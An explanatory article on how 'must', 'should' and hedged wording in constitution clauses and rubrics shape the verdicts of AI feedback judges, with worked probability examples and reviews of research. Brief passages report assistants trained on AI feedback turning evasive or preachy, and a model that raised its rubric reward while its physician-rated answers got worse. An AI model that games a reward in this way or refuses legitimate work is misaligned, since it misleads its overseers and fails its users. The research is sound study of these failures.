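# How emphatic, absolute and hedged wording changes the way AI feedback models enforce a clause

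## How a written clause becomes a training signal

Developers turn a language model, a system that predicts text, into a usable assistant by training it further on judgements about its answers. The usual method needs tens of thousands of these judgements. People can supply them, but a second language model can do so more cheaply by comparing answers against a written list of principles. The list is called a constitution, each principle is a clause, and the model that applies the clauses is a judge. A judge whose verdicts are used to train another model is a feedback model.

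Clauses are ordinary sentences, so they differ in force as well as in content. A human reader takes "must never" and "should generally avoid" as different instructions. A feedback model may not, or it may draw the distinction in a different place than the drafter would. This matters more in practice now that members of the public help to draft constitutions, and it is harder to study because AI judges can change their verdicts after almost any kind of rewording.

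A single example runs through what follows. It concerns personal information about private individuals, such as a home address or a phone number, and it has four versions:

1. The assistant must never reveal a private individual's personal information.
2. The assistant should not reveal a private individual's personal information.
3. The assistant should generally avoid revealing a private individual's personal information.
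4. The assistant must NEVER reveal a private individual's personal information.

Suppose a user pastes in an email thread about a burst pipe and asks for the neighbour's phone number that appears in it. Response A gives the number, and Response B declines for privacy reasons. Read literally, "must never" favours B, whether or not it is in capitals, while "generally" leaves room for A.

### From two responses to a reward

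*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) introduced the method of turning clauses into training data. The researchers trained an assistant at Anthropic using human judgements for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they replaced human judgements with a short constitution.

The training had two stages. In the supervised stage, a model answered a prompt that people or another model had written to provoke harmful output. It then criticised its answer under a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. The researchers repeated the cycle and then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers. The reinforcement learning stage produces the preference labels, which are the feedback model's judgments about which of two responses is better.

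It starts with two responses to the same prompt. The feedback model receives the conversation, one clause, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the closing words "The answer is:". It does not have to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" and rescale the pair to sum to one:

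p(B) = P(B) / (P(A) + P(B))

In the earlier phone number example, if the feedback model gives B a log probability of −0.5 and A a log probability of −2.0 (both figures are invented), the raw probabilities are about 0.61 and 0.14, and normalizing them gives a p(B) of about 0.82. Training can use 0.82 directly as a soft label, or replace it with a hard label that records B as 1 and A as 0.

The labels then train a preference model, a further language model that gives a single response a numerical score, s. In the usual form of this training, the loss for one pair is

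−p(B) · log σ(s(B) − s(A)) − p(A) · log σ(s(A) − s(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which converts a gap between scores into a probability. The loss is smallest when the gap s(B) − s(A) equals log(p(B)/p(A)), which for the phone number is 1.5. Under a hard label no finite gap is large enough, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart for as long as it runs. A soft label therefore passes on how confident the feedback model was, and a hard label throws that away.

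Finally, the assistant writes responses to a large set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant towards higher-scoring responses. The assistant does not see the clause during this stage, so the words "must never" can affect it only through the numbers the feedback model assigned to pairs of responses.

Training choices unrelated to the clause affect how much of the feedback model's confidence reaches the training signal. Bai and colleagues judged soft labels much better than hard ones when the feedback model answered at once. They suspected that this was because its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated at 80% were right about 80% of the time. When it reasoned in writing first, the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, and the probabilities jumped to nearly 0 or 1. They therefore clamped the probabilities,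 forcing each one into a fixed band. A band of 20 to 80% helped slightly and one of 40 to 60% helped more; without a clamp, the trained assistants drifted towards extreme responses. These were impressions of quality, not controlled measurements. In the narrower band, verdicts at 90% and 99% confidence both become 60%, so a clause that raised the feedback model's confidence from one to the other would not change the label.

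### One clause at a time, or the whole list

Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen clauses for this stage and drew one at random for each comparison. With 182,831 comparisons, an even draw would have used each clause about 11,400 times. They found that drawing from all sixteen gave a more robust preference model than applying a single clause to every pair.

Anthropic researchers again sampled one clause per comparison in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023). They wrote four clauses for each trait they wanted to discourage, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, and later a set of nine about the good of humanity. They noted that averaging the verdicts obtained with all the clauses on every pair might give better data, but left this to future work because it would take more computation.

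Over many similar pairs, random sampling approximates that average anyway, because the loss above is linear in the label. Sampling therefore dilutes the effect of any one clause's wording. Suppose a constitution has sixteen clauses, and fifteen of them have no bearing on the phone number and yield 0.5. If the privacy clause yields 0.80 for B in its mild version and 0.95 in its strong one, the stronger wording moves the average label from 0.519 to 0.528. Real clauses overlap more than the ones in this example.

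Sampling also settles the weight of each clause, meaning how much it counts when it conflicts with another. Every clause gets the same share of the draws. A "must" in the privacy clause cannot outrank a "should" in a clause about helpfulness, because the feedback model never has to apply the two to the same pair. (The original prompts did open with a few worked examples, each with its own randomly drawn clause, so other clauses were in view, but only as attached to other conversations.)

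More recent research prompts often present the whole constitution at once. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the method by searching for a short constitution that would let a judge reproduce a set of existing preference labels. The judge receives all the clauses together and returns one overall choice. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of prompt with constitutions of thirty clauses, asking a judge to weigh the full list and name the better response. It compares this with a procedure that uses the same clauses but has a model vote on each one separately, for A, for B or "not applicable", and follows the majority.

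The two procedures agreed on only 73.4% of held-out comparisons, averaged over three datasets and six models. The judge with the full list matched the original labels more often than the majority vote did (64.5% against 60.7%). Clifford and colleagues conclude that the judge applies its own rules for settling conflicts and filling gaps, since a flat list of clauses contains none. Agreement rose to 78.4% after they filtered out weak clauses and rewrote others to be less ambiguous. This matters for wording because a judge that sees "must" in one clause and "should" in the next may treat the difference as a ranking, whereas under one-clause sampling it has no second clause to compare.

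Which arrangement developers use today is harder to establish. Anthropic has described its assistant Claude as "trained with Constitutional AI", but the detailed accounts of one-clause sampling are in papers from 2022 and 2023. The whole-list prompts come from research on reconstructing preference data, so they don't show what a feedback model receives in a commercial training run in 2026. Evidence about wording therefore has to be read with both arrangements in mind.

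### Choice, pass or fail, and score

So far, the judge has chosen between two responses. Judges also rate single responses, either as pass or fail or with a number on a scale, and the same clause affects the verdict differently in each case.

To choose between two responses, the judge only has to decide whether copying out the neighbour's number is worse under the clause than declining to. It needs no standard of acceptability, because even if both responses leak something, it can prefer the one that leaks less. A pass-or-fail verdict requires a threshold for how large a departure counts as a breach. If the judge sees Response A alone and is asked whether it complies, it must decide whether repeating a number the user already has amounts to "revealing" it and, if so, whether "generally" excuses it. A numerical score, say from 0 for no breach to 4 for a grave one, requires a finer judgement,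 because the judge must decide how far the response is from perfect compliance.

The 2022 paper includes a task similar to each single-response format, though neither task involved a clause. In the one similar to pass or fail, Bai and colleagues asked models whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in 254 conversations. They chose only conversations that two human raters had placed at the very bottom or very top of a harmfulness scale, which excluded the borderline cases where a rule's wording would matter most. In the one similar to scoring, they trained a model to predict crowdworkers' ratings, from 0 to 4, of their own success at getting an assistant to produce harmful output.

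The formats can give different results for the same models. Kundu and colleagues compared three trained assistants, one of which had learned from AI feedback alone, with no human data on helpfulness, and had become evasive. That assistant looked the most harmless of the three on the 0 to 4 score, but its harmlessness rating in head-to-head comparisons by crowdworkers fell late in training. The instructions also differed, because the researchers had told the crowdworkers, but not the scoring model, to penalise evasive answers when both responses were harmless. Still, a result about strictness in one format should be tested before it is applied to another.

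The format of a verdict does not determine the type of label, since a choice can yield either a soft label or a hard one. Findeis and colleagues and Clifford and colleagues both told their judges to answer with only their choice, which gives hard labels. Kundu and colleagues began with soft labels but rounded them to hard ones for one preference model to match the binary human labels on helpfulness.

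### Clauses without "must"

A clause for a feedback model usually tells the model how to choose between responses rather than telling the assistant how to behave, so it has no place for an obligation word. In this comparison form, the privacy clause would read: "Choose the response that reveals less personal information about private individuals." All four versions of the example become that same sentence, because the comparison form keeps only the direction of the preference, which is the same for "must never", "should not" and "should generally avoid".

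The sixteen clauses of 2022 follow this pattern, worded as instructions to choose or as questions such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" None of them contains "must", "always" or "never", and only one contains "should". Two use capitals for emphasis, as in "Do NOT choose responses that are toxic, racist, or sexist", and another uses the softer "try to avoid" for responses that are too preachy. In all three, the emphatic or softening words apply to the judge's choice, not the assistant's conduct. Bai and colleagues mixed all sixteen clauses in training, so the effect of the capitals cannot be isolated from their results. They report that over-trained assistants became too harsh or fell back on stock phrases of reassurance, and that behaviour seemed to improve when they rewrote clauses to discourage overreaction. But the rewriting changed the content of the clauses, not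 just how forcefully they were worded.

The templates that researchers use to recover constitutions from preference data make the comparison form explicit. Findeis and colleagues told a model to explain each human choice with rules of ten words or fewer that begin "Select the response that...". Clifford and colleagues required the same opening and allowed twenty words. Because this fixed opening replaces obligation words, a constitution recovered this way will contain hardly any of them, however strongly the original annotators felt.

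Findeis and colleagues put the obligation in the surrounding prompt, telling the judge after the list of clauses, "You MUST follow the rules above if they apply." That sentence covers every clause equally, so it can make the judge follow the list more closely but cannot mark one clause as more binding than another.

Exceptions work better than obligation words. When Clifford and colleagues had a model revise inaccurate clauses, it often added a condition beginning with "unless", such as "unless the prompt explicitly requests general concepts" in a clause that favours actionable steps. The privacy clause could be revised the same way: "Select the response that withholds private individuals' personal information, unless the user supplied it." This exception decides the case of the neighbour's phone number in favour of Response A, whereas adding "generally" alone does not.

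A drafter who wants the feedback model to see the obligation word can instead include the whole clause in the comparison prompt: "Choose the response that better complies with this rule: the assistant must never reveal a private individual's personal information." The feedback model then has different wording to apply to the same pair of responses for each of the four versions.

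## What strong and weak wording can mean, and when it can change a label

Once the comparison prompt contains the whole clause, the feedback model has to interpret the difference between "must never" and "should generally avoid". A drafter who writes "must never" may want the clause to override any other it conflicts with, to apply without exceptions, or to prohibit even the smallest departure. She may also just feel strongly. The model should treat the same two responses differently depending on which of these she meant, but only some of them can change which response it picks.

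### Weight, scope, threshold and feeling

Weight matters only when clauses conflict. In the burst-pipe case, the privacy clause favours Response B and a clause about helpfulness would favour Response A, so giving the privacy clause more weight makes a verdict for B more likely. If two summaries of the thread are equally useful and one includes the neighbour's number for no reason, even a privacy clause with very little weight is enough to decide in favour of the other.

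Scope is the set of cases a clause covers. "Never" indicates that the clause applies in every case, while "generally" allows exceptions without specifying them. If the drafter meant the clause to cover only information the user doesn't already have, the neighbour's number is outside its scope, however much weight the clause is given.

Strong wording may instead set a stricter threshold for a breach. Suppose a response withholds the number but mentions that the neighbour lives upstairs and works nights. That is a breach under a strict threshold but not under a lenient one. Threshold and scope are easy to confuse because both can lead to a verdict of "no breach". A lenient threshold excuses only small disclosures in cases the clause covers, whereas a limit on scope excuses the whole case, however much the response reveals.

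Strong or hedged wording can also just reflect the drafter's state of mind. Someone whose former partner found her address online may write "NEVER" in a rule even though she would readily grant exceptions if asked. Someone else may write "should probably" because he is unsure whether the rule is wise. Neither has told the judge what to do about the neighbour's number. The people running a drafting process might decide to give less weight to clauses their drafters doubt, but they would have to state that decision explicitly for the judge to apply it.

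Two made-up clauses show that how important a clause is doesn't depend on how few exceptions it has. "The assistant must always spell the user's name as the user spells it" has no exceptions, and one wrong letter breaches it. But it is trivial, and nobody would want a judge to prefer a response that leaks a home address over one that misspells a name. "The assistant must not disclose a person's medical history" is grave, yet it has many exceptions: the person may be asking about herself, may have consented, may have published the facts, or may be unconscious while a paramedic asks about allergies. Outside those cases it should outweigh almost everything. A judge that takes "must" to mean both that a clause is important and that it has no exceptions will handle one of these clauses badly, either by ranking spelling above privacy or by preferring a response that refuses to answer the paramedic.

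The four versions of the privacy clause leave the same questions unanswered. Changing "must never" to "should not" might lower the weight, relax the threshold or admit exceptions. "Generally" seems to describe scope, while "avoid" describes an effort more than a result, which might relax the threshold. The capitals in "must NEVER" don't add cases or remove exceptions, so they express feeling unless the judge takes them as a request for extra weight.

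### Strong and weak necessity

Linguists class "must" and "have to" as strong necessity modals, and "ought" and "should" as weak ones. Silk, in *Weak and Strong Necessity Modals*, points out that "I should help the poor, but I don't have to" is consistent, but "I must help the poor, but it's not as if I should" is not. Björnsson and Shanklin, in *'Must', 'Ought' and the Structure of Standards*, discuss a well-known example: "Employees must wash hands. Non-employees really ought to wash their hands, too." This gives employees a duty and everyone else something closer to a recommendation.

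The best-known explanation was published in 2008 by the linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou. It uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could go, ranked by a primary standard such as the law. "Must" means that something holds in every top-ranked world. "Ought" means only that it holds in all of the top-ranked worlds that a secondary standard picks out as best. Because those worlds are part of the top-ranked group, "must" implies "ought", but not the reverse.

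In the example of the neighbour's number, the primary standard could be lawful handling of personal data and the secondary standard discretion. Repeating a number the user has just pasted in is presumably lawful, so some of the top-ranked worlds contain Response A, and "the assistant must not reveal it" is false. If every discreet world among them contains Response B, "the assistant should not reveal it" is true. On this explanation, "should" is weaker because it depends on an additional standard, and how bad a breach would be plays no part.

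*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) still uses this account, describing "should" and "ought" as universal claims over a smaller domain of worlds. It also shows that not every language uses separate words for strong and weak claims, as English does. In St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia, the single word *k'a* covers both strong and weak claims about what the evidence supports. Other languages build "ought" out of "must". In *Prolegomena to a theory of X-marking* (2023), von Fintel and Iatridou observe that the marking on counterfactual conditionals also appears on oughts and wishes. But *A square of necessities X-marking weak and strong necessity modals* reports that the Portuguese modals *dever* and *ter que* can both take this marking without becoming weaker. A translator therefore can't rely on a grammatical rule to preserve the difference between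 "must" and "should".

Björnsson and Shanklin dispute the 2008 account. In one of their examples, colleagues are scheduling a seminar. The speaker can't come on Monday, and the colleagues have promised to keep Tuesday free, which leaves Wednesday. The natural conclusion is "we have to schedule the seminar for Wednesday", even though it rests on two separate considerations. Conversely, someone who hears of a disaster may say "we ought to contribute to disaster relief" without having any primary standard in mind. So the number of standards cannot explain the difference between "have to" and "ought to".

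They propose that "must" refers to a requirement, which an option either meets or fails, while "ought" refers to a scale, on which options do better or worse. In their example, everyone agrees that Route 17 is a slightly better way to work than Highway 9. "We should take Route 17" is therefore right, but "we must take Route 17" is too strong, because no requirement rules out Highway 9.

A feedback model choosing between two responses can use "should not reveal" to rank them by how much each reveals. "Must not reveal" only lets it pass or fail each response, so the wording doesn't help it choose when both fail.

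On Silk's account, a speaker who says "ought" leaves open whether the consideration behind it outweighs others, while one who says "must" treats that as settled. Suppose someone torn between joining the Resistance and caring for an ailing mother says that family is very important. A friend who agrees would say "you ought to tend to your mother", because neither of them has ruled out that something else matters more. Once they agree that family comes before country, the friend would naturally say "you must". Silk also quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who wrote that "ought" often suggests "merely the weight of one set of considerations among others".

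Of the three accounts, Silk's comes closest to treating strength as weight. On that account, "should not reveal" would make privacy one consideration to weigh against others, and "must not reveal" would mean that privacy outweighs them. Björnsson and Shanklin's account treats strength as a threshold. The linguistic evidence doesn't show which of these a language model has learned from its training text, and a judge could easily use one in one prompt and another in the next.

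"Must" can also imply that the speaker has the authority to decide. In another of Silk's examples, a mother tells her daughter to take the safer of two trains. She can say "you must take the C-train" before anyone has agreed that safety matters more than speed, because the decision is hers. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about register in *The Deontic Gap*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed. They note that a parent's "you have to" and a notice that "patrons must" differ in the authority they invoke as well as in force. Their study, which covered how language models write and not how they judge, found that models used "should" and "have to" less than human writers did, but used "must", which suits formal prose, at least as often. Members of the public who help to write a constitution will often use the conversational forms, and a judge has to decide how much authority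 to read into them.

### What a hedge leaves open

Hedges are harder to interpret than obligation words, because people soften their sentences for reasons unrelated to the rule. A participant in a public consultation who writes "maybe the assistant could try not to hand out people's numbers" may be politely asking for an outright ban, just as "could you close the door?" is a request rather than a question about ability. Another may write the same sentence because she doubts the rule is good. A third may have exceptions in mind, such as a plumber's business line.

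A hedge can express doubt about facts or about priorities. *Weak Necessity*, a chapter on the meaning of "ought", distinguishes weak necessity based on probability from weak necessity based on priorities. In Silk's example of the first, "The colored pencils ought to be in the drawer", the speaker is unsure where the pencils are because they are occasionally on the shelf. In Silk's example of the second, "You ought to tend to your mother", the speaker leaves open whether some other value matters more. Likewise, a drafter who hedges the privacy clause may be unsure whether repeating a phone number does any harm, or whether preventing that harm is worth being less helpful. The drafter can address the first doubt by finding out more, and the second by deciding how much weight the clause should have.

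Weak wording can also come from someone who has no doubts. The commuters in Björnsson and Shanklin's example agree on every fact and priority, but they still say "should" because Route 17 is only slightly better. A judge that treats every "should" as a sign of uncertainty will give too little weight to rules their drafters were sure of.

A colleague could clear most of this up by asking the drafter for a case in which revealing the information would be right, but the judge has only the word "generally". Even if it correctly reads the word as implying exceptions, it must still guess whether the neighbour's number is one of them.

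### Words with meanings fixed by definition

Engineers who write internet standards faced a similar problem and solved it with a formal rule. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its specifications in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. Different companies build software from these texts, and their products may fail to connect if one team takes "should" as binding and another takes it as advice.

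RFC 2119, Bradner's *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (1997), defines each key word. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. SHOULD means that there may be "valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore a particular item", but that anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the full implications first. SHOULD NOT allows exceptions on the same terms, for cases where the behaviour is acceptable or even useful. MAY marks an item as truly optional, though software that leaves out an option has to be able to work with software that includes it, and vice versa. Bradner also tells authors to use these imperatives "with care and sparingly", where systems need them to work together or where they limit potential harm.

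Bradner noted that authors often capitalised the words, and this caused confusion about what a lower-case "must" meant. Leiba's *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (RFC 8174, 2017) settled the question by limiting the definitions to words in capitals. Lower-case words keep their normal English meanings. Leiba added that a sentence can be binding without any of these words. Authors who adopt the convention include a standard sentence near the start that tells readers how to interpret the words.

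Capitals in an RFC therefore mark a defined term, not emphasis. Under Leiba's rule, the capitals in "The assistant must NEVER reveal a private individual's personal information" would have no special meaning, because "NEVER" is not one of the defined words. The "must" is in lower case, so it would have its everyday meaning.

Bradner's definitions mainly set scope: MUST allows no exceptions, and SHOULD allows justified ones. They leave weight open because they don't rank one MUST above another, and they don't specify how closely software has to match a requirement to meet it. Bradner also addressed SHOULD to a person who makes a choice and can explain it. A judge that applies "SHOULD NOT reveal" to Response A can see the neighbour's number in the answer, but it usually can't see whether the assistant weighed the implications first. The drafters of a constitution could still adopt such definitions.

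### When strength changes the choice

A small model shows which kinds of strength can reach a preference label. It illustrates the arithmetic, and real judges need not follow it. Let sᵢ(r) be a score between 0 and 1 for how well response r satisfies clause i, and let wᵢ be that clause's weight. The total for a response under two clauses is

u(r) = w₁ · s₁(r) + w₂ · s₂(r)

and the probability that the judge prefers A is

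p(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (u(A) − u(B))))

where b controls how sharply a difference in totals turns into confidence. Here b is 5. The hard label is A whenever u(A) is larger than u(B), because p is then above 0.5.

The model is most informative when both responses do partly well, as they do on a new request about the same email thread. The user wants a note to the building manager about the leak. Response A mentions the neighbour by first name only, which leaves the manager unsure which flat to visit. Response B gives the neighbour's full name and flat number. On clause 1, about privacy, A scores 0.9 and B 0.6. On clause 2, about helpfulness, A scores 0.4 and B 0.8.

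| What the judge applies | u(A) − u(B) | p(A preferred) | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy clause alone, weight 1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | A |
| Privacy clause alone, weight 2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | A |
| Both clauses, weight 1 each | −0.1 | 0.38 | B |
| Both clauses, privacy weight 2 | 0.2 | 0.73 | A |
| Both clauses, privacy as pass or fail, both responses fail | −0.4 | 0.12 | B |

With only the privacy clause, doubling its weight makes the judge more confident in A but doesn't change its choice. No positive weight could reverse that choice, because a lead of 0.3 multiplied by a positive number is still a lead. When the judge also applies the helpfulness clause, which favors B by 0.4, the same doubling switches its choice from B to A. The two clauses balance at a privacy weight of 4/3, where privacy's weighted lead for A (4/3 × 0.3 = 0.4) equals helpfulness's lead for B.

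The last row shows how a drafter who changes "should" to "must" to protect privacy could get labels that protect it less. If "must never reveal" leads the judge to treat privacy as pass or fail, and even a first name counts as personal information, both responses fail and score 0 on the clause. The judge then decides on helpfulness and picks B, the response that reveals more. Giving the clause extra weight doesn't help, because both scores stay at 0. The result depends heavily on the pass mark. At 0.75, only A would pass and p would jump to 0.95, while at 0.5 both would pass and p would drop back to 0.12.

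A hedge can also change the label here, depending on how the judge reads it. Suppose the drafter wants privacy to count double, which gives a p of 0.73, but writes "generally" into the clause. If the judge reads the word as politeness, p stays at 0.73. If it reads the word as doubt and halves the weight, p falls to 0.38 and the choice flips to B. If it treats this note as an exception, it ignores the privacy clause and p falls to 0.12.

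Under one-clause sampling, every draw of the privacy clause yields A and every draw of the helpfulness clause yields B, whatever the weights, so "must" cannot outrank "should" in a hard label. With soft labels, the weights can have a small effect. With equal weights, the two clauses give A probabilities of 0.82 and 0.12, which average 0.47. Doubling the weight of privacy raises the average to 0.54, enough for a preference model trained on many such labels to favour A slightly. The 40 to 60% clamp that Bai and colleagues tried removes this effect, because the labels become 0.6 and 0.4 and average 0.5 in both cases.

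Scope and threshold can affect a hard label even when the judge sees only one clause, because they change the scores and not just the weight. If the privacy clause doesn't cover the neighbour's number, or if both responses fail it, the clause no longer favours either response. A judge that has to answer "(A)" or "(B)" will then decide on other grounds, such as its own preference for helpful answers.

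In this model, an experiment with only one clause cannot show why a change in wording moved p, because p depends only on the product of b, the weight and the gap between the two scores. If changing "should" to "must" moved p from 0.82 to 0.95, the judge may have given the clause more weight, spread its scores further apart or become more confident (a higher b), and the label would look the same in each case. A conflict between clauses can distinguish a change in confidence from the other two. Doubling b when both clauses apply makes the judge surer of B and lowers p from 0.38 to 0.27, whereas doubling the weight of the privacy clause, or the gap between its scores, raises p to 0.73.

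### How training systems combine clauses

Weighted sums are common in a newer style of training, in which a judge checks a single response against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and the system combines the verdicts into a reward. Developers often state a criterion's importance separately from its wording. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model label each criterion and turned the labels into numbers: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", a criterion about avoiding a common error. With the graded scores from the example above, labelling privacy "Essential" and helpfulness "Important" would narrowly tip the choice to A, with p at about 0.52.

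Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric with its labels and had it assign one overall score. This did best overall in their tests, and they found that fixed weights offered more control but could be brittle. With a single overall score, however, the judge has to work out for itself how much more "Essential" counts than "Important", just as it would with "must" and "should".

A plain sum cannot express a requirement that must be met however well a response scores on everything else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, noted that a sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory", and they added a gate. In their system, which trains models on questions about images, a score below 0.5 on any essential criterion sets the whole reward to zero, as do partial scores on two or more essential criteria. This is closer to what people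 mean by "must" than a large weight is, but when every response fails, they all score zero. In the worked example, a failed gate would cancel the helpfulness scores along with the privacy scores, so both totals would be zero and p would be 0.5. The more revealing response would no longer win, but the assistant would learn nothing from the label about which response was better.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much the way criteria are combined can matter, even when their wording stays the same. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. The model's score on the kind of criteria it trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Another language model, not clinicians, did the scoring. The researchers had also edited the untrained model's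 answers to 300 clinical cases to see how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item raised it by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase moved it. Under a weighted sum, then, a criterion could say "must" in capitals and a model could still ignore it with little loss of reward. When the researchers grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that each group counted only if all its members were met, training recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria.

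Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence either. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured the gap between a judge's average score for responses that satisfy a criterion and its average score for those that don't. A criterion's influence on the reward is its weight multiplied by this gap, and the gaps varied widely across criteria, partly because a judge is more decisive about some criteria than others. With Mistral-7B as the judge, rescaling the scores to make every gap equal lowered the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise around it. Reducing each verdict to pass or fail produced many ties, and the share fell to 31.4%.

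These findings suggest another way "must" could gain influence. If the word makes a judge more decisive about a clause, the gap between its scores widens and the clause counts for more, even though its weight is unchanged. If the word instead pushes the judge towards scoring pass or fail, the responses may tie. Fan and colleagues did not vary the wording of their criteria, so their results can't show which effect is more likely. Park, Lee and Choi (2025) did vary wording in *Deontological Keyword Bias* and found that obligation words strongly affect what models classify as an obligation, but they tested single sentences, not choices between responses.

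## How much a judge's verdict moves with wording alone

If a drafter changes "should not reveal" to "must not reveal" and the judge switches from Response A to Response B, the stronger word may be the reason. But the judge might also have switched if the drafter had written "should not disclose" or sent the original prompt a second time. A researcher needs to know how often judges change their verdicts after an equally strong paraphrase or a repeated prompt before attributing the switch to "must".

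### Rewording that keeps the meaning

The broadest measurement is *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which gave 880 items to twenty-five judges from eight developers. The judges decided whether a statement was true (250 items), rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 (250), picked the passage that better answered a search query (250), and picked the better of two responses (130). The last task is the closest to producing a preference label, although its prompt contained no clause to enforce.

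The judge evaluated each item twice, under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. For the true-or-false task, one pair was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". The sensitivity score is the share of items on which the judge gave the same answer both times, so a judge unaffected by rewording scores 1. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so a judge that gives the same wrong answer twice counts as stable.

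Judges also contradict themselves when nothing in the prompt has changed, because the services that run them don't always return the same output for the same input. To separate this noise from the effect of rewording, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent instructions a second time, unchanged, and calculated

change due to rewording = agreement across the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

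Averaged over judges, the change was −0.181 for coherence ratings, −0.057 for true-or-false verdicts, −0.045 for choosing the better response and −0.034 for choosing the more relevant passage. Rewording therefore led to four or five fewer agreements in every hundred choices between responses. The researchers had set 0.02 as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same developer, they could show that the losses on coherence ratings and true-or-false verdicts were larger than this, but could not show it for the two tasks that involved choosing between texts.

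Coherence did worst partly because it was rated on a five-point scale, which allows more ways to disagree. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss shrank from 0.181 to 0.074. A judge that gives scores will therefore tend to look more sensitive to wording than one that picks the better response, even if its underlying judgment shifts by the same amount.

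A judge's agreement may barely drop when a prompt is reworded because its ratings already vary when the prompt stays the same. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same rating every time the prompt was identical but on only 66.8% of items when the wording changed, a drop of 33 points. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating on 63.0% of identical prompts and 62.8% of reworded ones. Its ratings were already so noisy that rewording added almost no further disagreement. The researchers therefore left a judge out of a task's average if its agreement on identical prompts fell below 0.90.

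Agreement rates also understate changes in confidence. If a judge chooses A with probability p under one wording and q under the other, the expected loss of agreement is (p − q)². A rewording that moves the judge from 50% to 70% for A therefore lowers expected agreement by only 0.04, while a soft label would record the full 20-point shift.

These figures are a limited baseline for constitutions. Automatic checks confirmed that the two instructions in each pair asked for the same set of answers in the same direction, but no independent reader checked that they meant the same thing. All the prompts were in English, and none of the judges came from OpenAI. A judge's consistency also depends on how it is run. When the researchers sent Claude Haiku 4.5 the same items in batches of fifty through an agent harness (software that manages a model's work on longer tasks), its agreement with itself on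 coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684.

### Rewording that changes the strength

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did change the strength of a rule in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave five judges a written safety policy and records of what an AI agent had done, and asked whether the agent had acted safely. They then rewrote the policy and counted how many verdicts changed. One rewrite weakened "must not" to "should avoid". Others kept the meaning, for instance by replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from", or by moving the exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite of this second kind preserved the policy's force, scope and exceptions, among other things.

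The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. All columns except the last subtract the judge's disagreement with itself on identical prompts, so a negative figure means the rewrite changed fewer verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did.

| Judge | "must not" to "is prohibited from" | Exceptions moved to the front | "must not" to "should avoid" | Strict policy to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
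| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | −2.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.5 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 59.0 |

Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" had little effect. Only Gemini 3 Flash changed more than 5% of its verdicts, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for practical significance, and substituting the synonym changed almost as many. For four of the five judges, moving the exceptions changed more verdicts than weakening the rule did, even though the move left the policy's content unchanged. Each judge was tested on 200 to 500 records, so a difference of one percentage point between columns is only two to five verdicts.

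For the last column, the researchers swapped a strict policy for a lenient one that covered the same risks but set a higher bar for a breach, with phrases such as "clear and significant violations" in place of "any violation". Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, far more than in the other columns, and nearly all of them went from unsafe to safe. The test used a somewhat different sample and did not subtract repeat disagreement, but neither could account for a gap this wide. The judges followed the policy closely when it spelled out how serious a breach had to be, but mostly ignored the difference between "must not" and "should avoid" when that wording was the only clue.

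Judges can also become stricter without any change to the rule. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and notes from a review committee to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. They suggest the judges treated these official-looking additions as a sign that the policy was strict. A constitution laid out like a legal document might have the same effect, regardless of which obligation words it uses.

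These were all verdicts on a single record. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested strict wording on judges that had to choose between two responses. They gave five openly available models 619 pairs of responses from two sets of test questions. Each pair appeared in both orders under each of three instructions, making six conditions. The standard instruction was to choose the better or correct option. The strict one began "Apply the criterion strictly" and added that a response with "any material factual or instruction-following error should lose". The third was to check the facts and the instructions before choosing.

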